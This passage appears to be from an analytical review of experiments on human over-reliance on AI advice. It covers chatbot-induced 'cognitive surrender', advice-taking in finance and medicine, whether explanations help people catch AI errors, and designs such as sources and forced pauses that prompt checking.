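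*High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds* (Dolan, 2026) describes three experiments. In the first, 359 people in a laboratory and 81 online tried seven puzzles. Some participants could use a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to give confident wrong answers to certain puzzles. People without the chatbot got about 46% right. Those with access to it got 71% right when it was correct and about 31% when it was wrong. They opened the chat in more than half of the trials, and when they did, they followed over 90% of its correct answers and about 80% of its wrong ones.

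Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with hardly any scrutiny. They contrast it with using a tool, such as a calculator, to support one's own reasoning. Whether people lost anything by it depended on how often the chatbot was right, although the name suggests a clear loss. Going by the averages in the first experiment, people would have done better with a chatbot than without one if it was right more than about 38% of the time and they used it in the same way. The 80% figure also covers only the trials in which people chose to ask the chatbot, which were probably the puzzles they found hardest.

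In the second experiment, a 30-second limit lowered overall accuracy, but people kept relying on the chatbot. In the third, half of the 450 participants were offered a 20-cent bonus and told immediately whether each answer was right. This group rejected 42% of the wrong advice, compared with 20% for the other group. Because the bonus and the feedback came together, the experiment can't show which of them helped. Even with both, people accepted more than half of the wrong answers to puzzles they could have solved themselves.

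### When people say one thing and do another

In the Wharton experiments, people who reported more trust in technology were more likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers. Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making* reports that, in a study using real and synthetic faces, people with a positive view of AI also seemed more easily misled by its guidance. But studies that compare AI with human advisers repeatedly find that people say they prefer the human yet use the AI's advice just as much.

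*AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso and Kappes, 2023) reports two such experiments, with 138 and 578 participants. People first rated their preference for an AI or human adviser from 0 (strongly prefer AI) to 100 (strongly prefer a human). They then played an investment game for real money. In each round they chose an investment, received advice from an AI or a person, and chose again. The average preference was 56.78, slightly favouring a human. The average weight of advice was 0.43 and didn't differ between the two kinds of adviser.

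A score of 57 is close to indifference, and people with strong preferences did take more advice from the adviser they favoured, so it would be too strong to say that these people distrusted AI and obeyed it anyway. Their stated intention to take the advice predicted their behaviour better than their preference did. In a questionnaire, asking about a particular adviser's advice therefore seems to reveal more than asking which type of adviser people like.

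The gap is wider in *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025), which reports three paid experiments with 1,176 people. Participants followed investment recommendations from ChatGPT more often than those from a financial professional, and were more satisfied with them. Yet when participants in one experiment could choose their adviser, most chose the professional, not foreseeing how much they would like the AI's advice.

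Moral advice shows a similar split. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett found that participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy than LLMs, but that LLMs persuaded them just as much about everyday dilemmas. In *People devalue generative AI's competence but not its advice*, participants thought less of an adviser when they learned that it was an AI, but did not think less of its advice.

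These results differ partly because the researchers asked different questions. *Me vs. the machine?* asked people to compare human and AI advice in the abstract. They preferred human advice on nine topics out of ten, most strongly on dating, and preferred AI only on technology and software. A participant in an investment game has to decide whether to use a single recommendation, and may find AI advice better than none even if she would rather have a human's. People may still choose the human when they have a choice, which would also explain why a meta-analysis described in the American Marketing Association's *When consumers prefer human advice over AI and what policymakers should know* finds a strong preference for human advice when people have to act on it. But people usually turn to chatbots when no human adviser is available, as with the student at two in the morning.

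In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two virtual index funds, one strictly better than the other. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of good choices by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund cut it by almost 30. The chatbot was no less persuasive when the researchers presented it as a bank's and disclosed the bank's interest. Human advisers whom the researchers paid to promote a fund also swayed participants, but less than the chatbot did.

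This result is discouraging for transparency. Hardwig counts an adviser's stake in the answer among the grounds for refusing to defer, and the researchers had told these participants about such a stake. One experiment with virtual funds doesn't establish how people treat their savings. But the disclosure was easy to make, clear and relevant, so its failure can't be explained by technical detail that nobody could follow.

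### What surveys add

Surveys reach far more people than experiments, but they rely on people's own accounts. The largest recent one, *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne with the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. About two-thirds said they used AI regularly, but fewer than half were willing to trust it. Among employees who used it at work, about two-thirds said they had relied on its output without checking its accuracy, and more than half said they had made mistakes because of it.

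People who admit to using AI output without checking it are not necessarily over-relying on it. Someone who has AI reword an email and sends it unread has probably done no harm. The answers also can't show whether people skipped the check on something important once or do so daily. The survey is more useful as evidence that low general trust doesn't stop people from relying on AI, which a laboratory study of a few hundred people could only suggest.

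A survey by the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial services in Britain, asked more specific questions of people aged 18 to 40 who invest or are thinking about it. International Adviser's *Young investors placing too much trust in AI, FCA says* gives the results:

- 73% knew that AI can provide inaccurate information.
- 86% understood that they needed to check the sources it refers to.
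- 38% were happy to make an investment decision based only on its output.
- 44% wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated.
- 32% thought they would get compensation if they lost money by acting on it.

The second and third figures add up to 124%, so if everyone answered both questions, at least 24% of these investors agreed that they should check the sources and were also happy to decide without doing so. They resemble Nguyen's memory researcher, who doubts memory in general but not in the particular case. The last two answers show a different mistake, about who stands behind a chatbot rather than how it works, and a sentence on the screen could correct it.

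Reluctance to use AI is also growing. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) found that 42% of 2,055 British adults polled in June 2026 deliberately limited how much AI they used, largely because of worries about privacy and security. Those worries have little to do with whether AI's answers are right, and nothing in the poll suggests that these people check the answers more when they do use it.

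### Is complexity the cause?

All these results are consistent with the idea that people over-rely on systems because they can't understand them. But none of the experiments varied how hard the system was to understand, so several other explanations also fit.

| Experiment | What the researchers varied | How a participant could have checked |
|---|---|---|
| Skitka's flight simulator | Whether people had an aid | Look at the gauges |
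| Robinette's evacuation | Whether the robot had failed earlier | Go back to the known door |
| Bogert's crowds | Source of the advice, size of the crowd | Count, with patience |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | Access to AI, payment | Find the film |
| Shaw and Nave | Access to a chatbot, its accuracy, time limits, rewards | Work through the puzzle |
| Musso and Kappes | Human or AI adviser | Wait for the result |

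Comparing AI with human advisers doesn't isolate the effect of opacity either. A financial professional's reasoning is also hidden from the client, so if people follow ChatGPT's advice more than the professional's, opacity alone can't explain the difference.

Difficulty is a better candidate explanation, and Bogert's experiment supports it directly, though a question can be hard without the system being opaque. Fluency may also have increased reliance in the chatbot studies, but none of them compared fluent wrong answers with halting ones, and people followed the evacuation robot without any fluent prose to persuade them. Low stakes clearly explain part of the result. In the film experiments, payment made people ask for AI advice less often, from 5.27 to 4.53 questions out of six in the third study. But the sums were tiny, and nobody knows whether people would behave the same way with a mortgage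 at stake.

The flight simulator and Wharton puzzle studies are the strongest evidence against complexity as the main cause of over-reliance. Participants followed wrong output that they could have checked within seconds by reading the gauges or doing a little arithmetic, and understanding the aid or the chatbot would have added nothing to those checks. Over-reliance evidently doesn't require an opaque system, and seems to require only a ready answer and a check that takes some effort.

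Opacity probably matters more once someone wants to check. With a bonus and feedback, the Wharton participants caught twice as many wrong answers because they could check the answers in their heads, but no bonus would have helped a subpostmaster find a bug in Horizon. To separate the effect of opacity from that of checking time, researchers would need to give people identical advice from a system they can follow and from one they can't, and independently vary how long it takes to check an answer.

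## Experiments: what happens when the AI explains its advice

The most direct way to test transparency is to give two groups the same advice and show only one group the reasoning behind it. If explanations work as their supporters hope, that group should accept more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice. In most experiments, it accepts more right advice but is no better than the other group at rejecting wrong advice, and is sometimes worse.

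### Two warnings from 2021

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple statistical model. Everyone saw the model's estimates, but only some saw how it calculated them, by multiplying features such as floor area by fixed amounts and adding up the results. When the model used just two features, people who saw the calculation understood it well enough to predict the model's estimates better than those who didn't. But they did not follow the model more closely, and people who saw the calculation were worse at correcting its large mistakes, such as pricing an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high.

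The visible and hidden models were identical, so this experiment isolates the effect of transparency, which studies of unexplained advice cannot do. It is also evidence against the idea that people will spot a model's errors if they can follow its calculation. The researchers' best guess was information overload, meaning that people with more numbers to read paid less attention to the odd apartment. That seems to be a problem with crowded screens and hurried users more than with interpretable models in general. Rudin's team did find false assumptions by studying its models' results, but its members were specialists whose job was to study the models.

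In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues noted that earlier studies had found benefits from explanations when the AI alone was more accurate than the people it advised. In that situation, anything that makes people follow the AI more will raise their scores, even if it doesn't help them tell good advice from bad. They therefore chose tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good, such as judging whether a review was positive and answering logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. AI advice improved people's results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right. Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues report in *Explanations considered harmful* (2024) that researchers often call this kind of result the "white box paradox".

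### Medical students and persuasive reasons

LLMs can now write reasons that sound like a colleague's. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, tested such reasons on 257 medical students at a large Chinese teaching hospital. Each student read 15 cases and had to choose the right drug for each patient from five options. The procedure for each case had four steps:

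1. The student divided 100 percentage points among the five drugs, according to how likely she thought each was to be right.
2. She predicted how much more certain the AI's advice would make her.
3. She read the advice, which GPT-4o had written in advance. Half the students saw only a recommendation, and the other half also saw a paragraph of medical reasoning.
4. She divided the 100 points again.

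The formula for paying students gave them more money when they put more points on the right drug, and it rewarded them for giving their honest probabilities. The AI was right about 73% of the time, while the students had averaged 62% without help in a short test beforehand. The table shows the average probability they assigned to the right drug after reading the advice.

| | Without explanation | With explanation | Change |
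|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 points |
| AI wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 points |

The explanations improved accuracy by 3.3 points overall, because the AI was right in nearly three cases out of four. But they mostly helped students who had initially favoured a wrong drug and harmed those who had initially favoured the right one. When the AI was right, an explanation raised the final probability that students in the first group gave the right drug by 13.9 points. When the AI was wrong, students in the second group gave the right drug an average final probability of 35.7% without an explanation and 21.3% with one.

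To account for this, Khanna and colleagues adapt Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. In their version, an explanation multiplies the weight a student gives the advice by exp(λq). Here q is how good the explanation seems to her, from 0 to 1, and λ is how easily explanations sway her. If either is zero, the multiplier is 1 and the explanation changes nothing. The multiplier grows as q and λ increase.

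Suppose a student thinks drug B has a 30% chance of being right, and an AI that she knows is right 73% of the time recommends it. By Bayes' rule, she should now give drug B a probability of about 82%. If a good explanation doubles the weight of the advice, she will give it about 90%, leaving 10% instead of 18% for the other four drugs combined. The multiplier is the same whether the AI is right or wrong, so when the AI is wrong, the explanation lowers the probability she gives to the right drug. The model assumes that explanations for wrong advice are, on average, as good as explanations for right advice, because an LLM writes to support whatever answer it has reached.

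The students' answers fit the idea of a general boost fairly well. The researchers worked backwards from each student's two sets of probabilities to calculate how accurate she must have thought the AI was.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | 83.9% | 88.2% |
| When the AI was wrong | 75.8% | 79.2% |

The paper emphasises that 88.2% is 15.2 points above the AI's true accuracy of 73%, but explanations accounted for only 4.3 of those points. Students gave more weight to right advice than to wrong advice, so they could tell the two apart to some extent, and by this measure explanations barely changed that ability. The researchers also measured how far students moved their points and found that explanations increased the movement more for wrong advice than for right advice. They conclude that explanations impair judgement. The difference may instead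 have arisen because students who already agreed with right advice had less room to move.

Half the students in each group saw probabilities, such as 70% for one drug and 30% for another, instead of a single recommendation. The researchers expected this to protect them, but report that it made the harm from explanations worse. When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered accuracy by 6.6 points among students who saw probabilities and by 3.1 points among those who saw one recommendation. That 3.5-point difference may be noise, since its standard error (a measure of how much chance could shift it) is about 3.2 points. Without explanations, students who saw probabilities did better on these cases than those who saw one recommendation. Even with an explanation, they gave the right drug 11.6%, compared with 10.4% for students who saw a single recommendation and no explanation. Showing probabilities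 therefore seems to have helped when the AI was wrong, although it didn't cancel the effect of a persuasive explanation.

Khanna, Wang and colleagues' *AI Transparency Paradox*, an earlier version of the paper, reports different effects for the same numbers of students and decisions: a gain of 4.3 points when the AI was right and a loss of 4.6 when it was wrong. It also puts the net benefit at 3.2 points, but that figure leaves out the losses, and subtracting them gives about 1.9. The direction of each effect is the same in both versions, so it is a safer finding than the exact size.

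### Lay people, physicians and skin disease

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of explanation. The researchers showed 623 people without medical training 12 photographs of moles each and asked whether each mole was harmless or a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Everyone who used the AI saw its prediction and how confident it was. Some also saw a heat map, similar photographs, or an explanation by GPT-4V, an LLM that can read images. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was always right about ten and wrong about two. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026, and Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* quotes the same main effects, rounded to 13 and 21 points.

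The next table gives the change in people's accuracy, in percentage points, compared with their judgements without the AI.

| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Prediction and heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Prediction and similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Prediction and LLM explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

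The rows are in the same order in every column. The more a display helped people when the AI was right, the more it hurt them when the AI was wrong, as you'd expect if each display simply made people follow the AI more. The differences in the last column were not statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that LLM explanations were the best overall. When the AI was wrong, an LLM explanation hurt people more than a bare prediction did, and that difference was barely significant.

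The explanations rarely described features that weren't in the photograph. More often, they applied a real medical criterion to an ambiguous case. For one harmless but irregular mole, the AI predicted melanoma, and the explanation pointed out that one half did not match the other. A dermatologist would know how much asymmetry is worrying, but most people would look again and see only that the mole was asymmetrical. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that lay people found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to the LLM may have encouraged a confident tone, so a more hesitant explanation might do less damage.

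In a second experiment, 153 primary care physicians typed in their diagnoses of skin diseases shown in photographs. Predictions without explanations raised the accuracy of their first choice the most, by about 26 points, compared with about 18 with LLM explanations, but the difference was not significant. Wrong predictions hardly lowered their accuracy, and the researchers conclude that medical expertise protected them.

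This conclusion goes further than the evidence. Without AI, the physicians' first choice was right only 11.5% of the time, which left little room for wrong advice to lower their scores. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one would have scored the same. The comparison with lay people, who chose between two answers on an easier task, therefore can't show that physicians caught more errors.

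Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, who deferred to the AI more often than the physicians did. That comparison is fairer because both groups had the same task. But the researchers classified participants as deferential if they got no case right when the AI was wrong, and a student could get those cases wrong through ignorance, without following the AI. Expertise probably helps, since a physician can compare an explanation with what she already knows, but this study is a poor measure of the effect. Even the physicians became more deferential when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own.

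### How accurate the AI has to be

An explanation that increases both gains and losses can be worth having if the AI is right often enough. The melanoma results allow a rough estimate of how often. Compared with a bare prediction, an LLM explanation added 4.8 points to lay people's accuracy when the AI was right (13.4 minus 8.6) and subtracted a further 6.5 when it was wrong (21.1 minus 14.6). If p is the share of cases in which the AI is right, the gains and losses balance when:

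4.8p = 6.5(1 − p)

This gives a break-even accuracy of p = 6.5 ÷ 11.3, or about 58%, below which lay users do better on average with the prediction alone. The AI in the experiment was right 83% of the time, so the explanation comes out 2.9 points ahead. For the medical students, the same calculation gives a break-even accuracy of 44% with the later figures and 52% with the earlier ones.

The 58% threshold is rarely useful as a safeguard. By the same method, a bare prediction improves on lay people's unaided judgement only if the AI is right more than about 63% of the time, and a prediction with an LLM explanation only if it is right more than about 61% of the time. An AI that is right 60% of the time would make these people worse at spotting melanomas with or without the explanation. For any AI accurate enough to be worth consulting, adding the explanation will therefore raise average accuracy,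 however many of the AI's errors it leads people to accept.

The calculation assumes that the effects stay the same as the AI's accuracy changes, which is unlikely. People might learn to discount explanations from a system that was wrong two times in five. A very accurate system might make only subtle errors, which people would miss even without an explanation. The four effects are also estimates, so 58% is the middle of a wide range.

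It also treats all mistakes as equally harmful. With an AI that is right 83% of the time, the explanation stops being worthwhile once following a wrong prediction does about 3.7 times as much harm as accepting a right one does good. Missing a melanoma could easily be that much worse than worrying about a harmless mole. In the experiment, most of the improvement from AI assistance came from recognising harmless moles, so the average is a poor guide to what patients would gain.

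### Explanations that people can test

*The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) was first presented as a warning against explanations, but it contains the result most favourable to them. In its small first study, 27 people did visual puzzles in which they had to find the missing panel in a grid of shapes. They chose an answer, saw the AI's prediction, and then saw an explanation, with a chance to change their answer each time. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% after the prediction and was 49% after the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation.

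A second study compared separate groups of 20 people. Each person solved ten puzzles with an AI that answered six correctly. The researchers measured error recovery, the share of the AI's wrong answers that people rejected and replaced with the right one. It was 16% in the group that saw LLM explanations and 38% in the group that saw the probability the AI assigned to each possible answer. The first version of the paper presented this as strong evidence that fluent explanations hide errors.

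The evidence is weaker than that. Error recovery differed significantly across the conditions as a whole, but Cohen and colleagues reported no separate test comparing these two groups, and with 20 people in each, the size of the gap is very uncertain. They also reported the same test result, to two decimal places, for differences in error recovery and in overall accuracy, though these are separate measures. They later retitled the paper *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, which drops the emphasis on persuasion.

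The third study used LSAT questions, again with 20 people in each group and an AI that was right 60% of the time.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Errors recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Prediction and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Prediction and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Prediction and LLM explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

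People with LLM explanations accepted more right answers and corrected more wrong ones, as supporters of transparency hope, so the explanations helped at any level of AI accuracy. These people also did better than the AI alone. Bansal and colleagues had also used LSAT questions but found no such benefit, so the type of question can't be the only reason for the difference. The newer explanations may have been clearer, or the 20 people tested may have been unusually good at logic.

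Explanations may help here and not with the visual puzzles because an LSAT question supplies all the information needed to answer it, so a reader can compare each step of the explanation with the text. She can spot a mistake if she reads "all managers attended the meeting" in the explanation but only "some managers" in the question. Checking a description of how shapes rotate across a grid takes more effort than believing it. Lay people who read about a mole's irregular border can see the border, but don't know what would count as normal. An explanation may therefore reduce over-reliance when it makes the answer easier to check, and increase it when it only makes the answer sound better. This remains a guess, because none of these experiments varied how easily people could check the explanation while keeping it equally fluent.

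A larger experiment with specialists seems to support the hopeful view. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with scans and a short description of the patient. Some worked alone, and the others received one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a short answer with little or no explanation. The researchers conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the AI's errors.

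But GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, in 16 of the 20 cases instead of 15. That one extra case could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points. The radiologists also didn't reject wrong advice more often when it came with step-by-step reasoning. They followed about 30% of those wrong diagnoses, and between 25% and 31% of the wrong ones given as short answers. The step-by-step format still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted statistically for whether the AI was right. When they kept only the cases in which all three kinds of advice were right or all were wrong, the format no longer had a significant effect, though this also removed cases where it might have mattered most.

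The clearest effect came from the third format, a list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification. Radiologists who saw this list followed the AI's first choice in 63% to 80% of the cases where it was wrong. Doctors make such lists themselves to avoid settling on an answer too soon, but Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options can look like a complete set, so physicians stop looking for others. If they are right, admitting uncertainty can increase over-reliance when it makes people think someone has already considered everything.

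### Why average accuracy can rise while errors get through

The effect of an explanation on average accuracy depends heavily on how often the AI is right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) shows this with an experiment in which 240 people judged whether the asking price in a used-car advertisement was reasonable. They had advice from an AI that used both photographs and technical details. Everyone saw the AI's overall verdict, which was right 75% of the time. Some also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and the details alone, some saw written explanations, and some saw both.

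| | Overall verdict only | Separate verdicts and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Right decisions | 61.8% | 66.9% |

People who saw everything accepted 9.6 points more of the right advice and rejected 8.4 points less of the wrong advice. That is almost what would happen if they had simply agreed with the AI more often, without getting any better at telling when it was right. They still made more right decisions, because the AI gave three times as much right advice as wrong advice. (Across the four groups, the differences in how often people rejected wrong advice could have been due to chance, whereas the differences in how often they accepted right advice were significant.)

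For a yes-or-no decision, suppose an explanation makes people agree with the AI x points more often, whether it is right or wrong. They gain x on the share of cases where the AI is right, p, and lose x on the rest. Average accuracy therefore changes by:

xp − x(1 − p) = x(2p − 1)

This is positive whenever the AI is right more than half the time, and it grows as the AI becomes more accurate. For example, an AI might be right in 90% of 1,000 decisions, with an explanation that increases agreement by 8 points.

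| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers rejected (of 900) | 180 | 108 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 100) | 60 | 68 |
| Total mistakes | 240 | 176 |

The explanation removes 64 mistakes on balance, so a company that measured only total accuracy would correctly report an improvement. But the explanation also reduces the number of AI errors that people catch from 40 to 32, which makes them worse at their job if the company keeps them in the process specifically to catch those errors.

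The remaining mistakes are also of a different kind. People who wrongly reject good advice do so for their own reasons, so their mistakes tend to be scattered, but people who accept the same wrong answer from a system all make the same mistake, and it is likely to recur in every similar case. For example, loan officers at one bank might each misjudge a few applicants, while those at another all refuse applicants from one postcode because the software gives a tidy reason for doing so. These are different problems, but a table of average accuracy does not show the difference.

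Mishra and colleagues also found that showing separate verdicts made people follow the AI more when the two verdicts agreed, and made no difference when they disagreed. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time in both situations, which made agreement useless as a sign of accuracy. Participants had no way of knowing this, and it was reasonable for them to find agreement reassuring, because outside the laboratory two sources that agree usually are more reliable. But the two verdicts came from the same LLM, and users who see several panels of matching output may easily mistake them for several opinions.

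iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes an experiment in which people screened real submissions to MIT Solve, a competition for social innovations. AI recommendations without explanations improved their decisions. Adding explanations made people follow the recommendations more often but did not improve their decisions further.

### What the pooled evidence adds

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate. In 2022, Schemmer and others published the one most directly relevant to explanations. Mishra and colleagues report that it found AI assistance improved people's performance, but explanations gave no additional benefit over predictions alone. It predates the widespread use of LLM explanations, so it can't show whether fluent reasons work better than the feature weights and heat maps used at the time. An average effect near zero could also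 hide large effects in opposite directions, such as those among the medical students, which would cancel out if the AI were right about half the time.

A larger meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), covered 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, and explanations made no significant difference to this. That is a high standard, because a team can do much better than the person alone and still do worse than the AI, but it is the right one for deciding whether to keep a person in the process to improve accuracy. No group in the used-car experiment met it. The best group made the right decision 67% of the time, while the AI alone was right 75% of the time.

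Reviews of medical imaging look more positive. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* counts 34 studies that measured the effect of explanations on clinicians' decisions. Twenty-three reported an improvement, six had mixed results, four found no effect and one found harm. The review sorts studies by the direction of their results without calculating a pooled effect, so a small study counts as much as a large one. The count also can't show whether clinicians caught more of the AI's errors, because decisions can improve on average when people merely follow a good system more often.

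The newer experiments agree more closely than their titles suggest. Explanations usually lead people to accept more correct advice. They also led the medical students and lay people to accept more wrong advice, but did not clearly do so in the used-car experiment or the visual puzzles. Only the LSAT study offers good evidence that an explanation helped people catch more errors, and it had 20 people in the relevant group. Studies of understanding and trust are more common, but they can't substitute for evidence about catching errors. In the medical imaging review, 25 of 33 studies found that explanations helped clinicians understand the AI's output, but one study found that what clinicians understood often differed from what they thought they understood. Only six studies in the review measured safety, and two of those reported harm.

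## Experiments: what gets people to check the advice

If explanations help people catch an AI's mistakes only when they make the answer easier to check, researchers should be able to produce the same benefit by changing only the effort of checking. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) did this with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They think over-reliance is more a choice, though often an unconscious one, than a fixed weakness of the mind. In their account, a person can solve the task herself, check the AI's answer, or just accept it. She weighs the effort against what she stands to gain, and checks when preventing errors is worth the effort.

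A simple version of this idea is that checking is worthwhile when:

c < eL

Here c is the verification cost, e is the chance that the answer is wrong, and L is the loss from acting on a wrong answer. If a mistake would cost a user £10 and the AI is wrong one time in five, a check that always finds the mistake is worth up to £2 of her time. If the AI is wrong one time in a hundred, the same check is worth 10p. People may therefore sensibly check a better system less often, and so follow a larger share of its wrong answers.

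### Five experiments with mazes

Each maze had four possible exits, and only one was correct. The AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people in pilot studies who worked alone. For some participants, the AI also explained its suggestion by highlighting a route to that exit. When the AI was wrong, the route ran through a wall, so anyone who followed the line could see the mistake.

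The five experiments involved 731 people in all, and some comparisons reused participants from an earlier one.

1. The researchers varied the size of the maze. The highlighted route made no difference to over-reliance in small and medium mazes but reduced it in large ones, where tracing a line is much quicker than finding the way out.
2. They gave some people the same route in words ("left, up, right"). These people over-relied more than those who saw the highlighted route, and no less than those who saw no explanation.
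3. They turned the line blue after it crossed a wall. Over-reliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw this version.
4. They paid either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct answer. People over-relied less at the higher rate.
5. They offered 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion, or fewer credits for solving it with an explanation as well. People gave up about 17 more credits for the explanation in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for a written one.

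The second experiment is the most useful for the debate about transparency. Both groups received the same true information about the AI's route, but it helped only the people who could check it easily.

The cost-benefit account is hard to refute, however. Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted that explanations would help in medium mazes too, and when they didn't, suggested that those mazes weren't hard enough. If researchers infer the effort of checking from whether people checked, the account can fit any result. The fifth experiment partly avoids this problem by separately measuring how much people value an explanation. Nobody has made a similar measurement for the students in Skitka's flight simulator, who missed events they could have seen by glancing at a gauge. Perhaps even a glance seemed like too much effort while they were steering.

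### Explanations that let the user verify the answer

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue more generally that when someone has to decide whether to accept a single answer, an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets her verify the answer. They compare the maze to problems in computer science whose solutions are slow to find but quick to check. The AI searches and the person checks, so together they can do better than either alone, even if the AI is less accurate than the person.

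The same kind of explanation can work for one question and fail for another. A highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia is enough to confirm where Einstein was born. But if the enthusiastic phrases in a film review are highlighted, the user still can't tell whether the reviewer liked the film, because the review may conclude that it was terrible. In a maze with three exits, a route to one exit doesn't prove that it is the nearest. To check that, the user needs the shortest route to each exit.

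Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation allowed verification. In the five where it did, people with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people with the AI also did better than either alone when they saw just the AI's answer and its confidence. But Fok and Weld classified the results themselves, presumably knowing the outcomes. They classed explanations of LSAT questions as not allowing verification, yet in a later experiment by Cohen and colleagues, such explanations helped people correct more of the AI's errors.

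Their argument also implies that an explanation can help with a single decision without being faithful to how the AI reached its answer. A highlighted route out of a maze is just as useful if the AI found the exit some other way. Faithfulness matters more for predicting how the system will behave on the next maze.

### Sources, contradictions and cited clues

Links to sources are a common way to make an LLM's answer easier to check. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight factual questions with two possible answers each. The questions were hard enough that fewer than half of the people in a pilot test got them right. A fictional LLM answered half of them correctly. Its answers came with or without an explanation, and with or without three links.

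| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones when they were shown only sources, but more of both when they were shown only explanations. Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the reduction in wrong answers accepted.

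Of the 308 people, 189 never opened a link. People accepted wrong answers 63% of the time when they opened a source and 76% of the time when they didn't. That difference may exaggerate the effect of reading the source, because more careful people may have been more likely to click. The links also made people more confident on questions the LLM had got wrong, although most of their final answers were still wrong. The sources in this experiment were real and mostly accurate, which users can't count on, as the lawyers who filed unchecked court citations learned.

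Some of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations were contradictory, and the contradictions arose by chance, so those questions may have differed in other ways. Still, a reader can notice a contradiction without looking anything up. A developer who removed contradictions from an LLM's explanations without making its answers more accurate would therefore remove a useful warning.

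Evidence already in front of the user may work in a similar way. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams with AI programs. On bonus questions, each team agreed on its own answer, saw the answers, confidence scores and explanations of two AI programs, and then gave a final answer. Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. The researchers didn't assign the explanations at random, so programs that cited clues may have been more convincing for other reasons. Players were also drawn to explanations with quotations, although quotations were not among the best signs that an answer was right.

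### Forced pauses and deciding first

Designers can also make it harder to accept an answer without thinking, using what psychologists call cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them on 199 people, who picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in photographs of meals and chose a replacement for it. The AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some people had to click a button to see its suggestion, some had to decide before seeing it, and some had to wait 30 seconds for it. The comparison groups saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately.

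The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the main results combine them. When the AI was wrong, the share of people who chose its wrong ingredient fell from 64% to 48%. The share who found the right one rose from 8% to 27%, compared with 49% of people who had no AI. On the full decision, which included the replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which was not a significant difference. Across all the meals, the forcing designs did not improve people's decisions.

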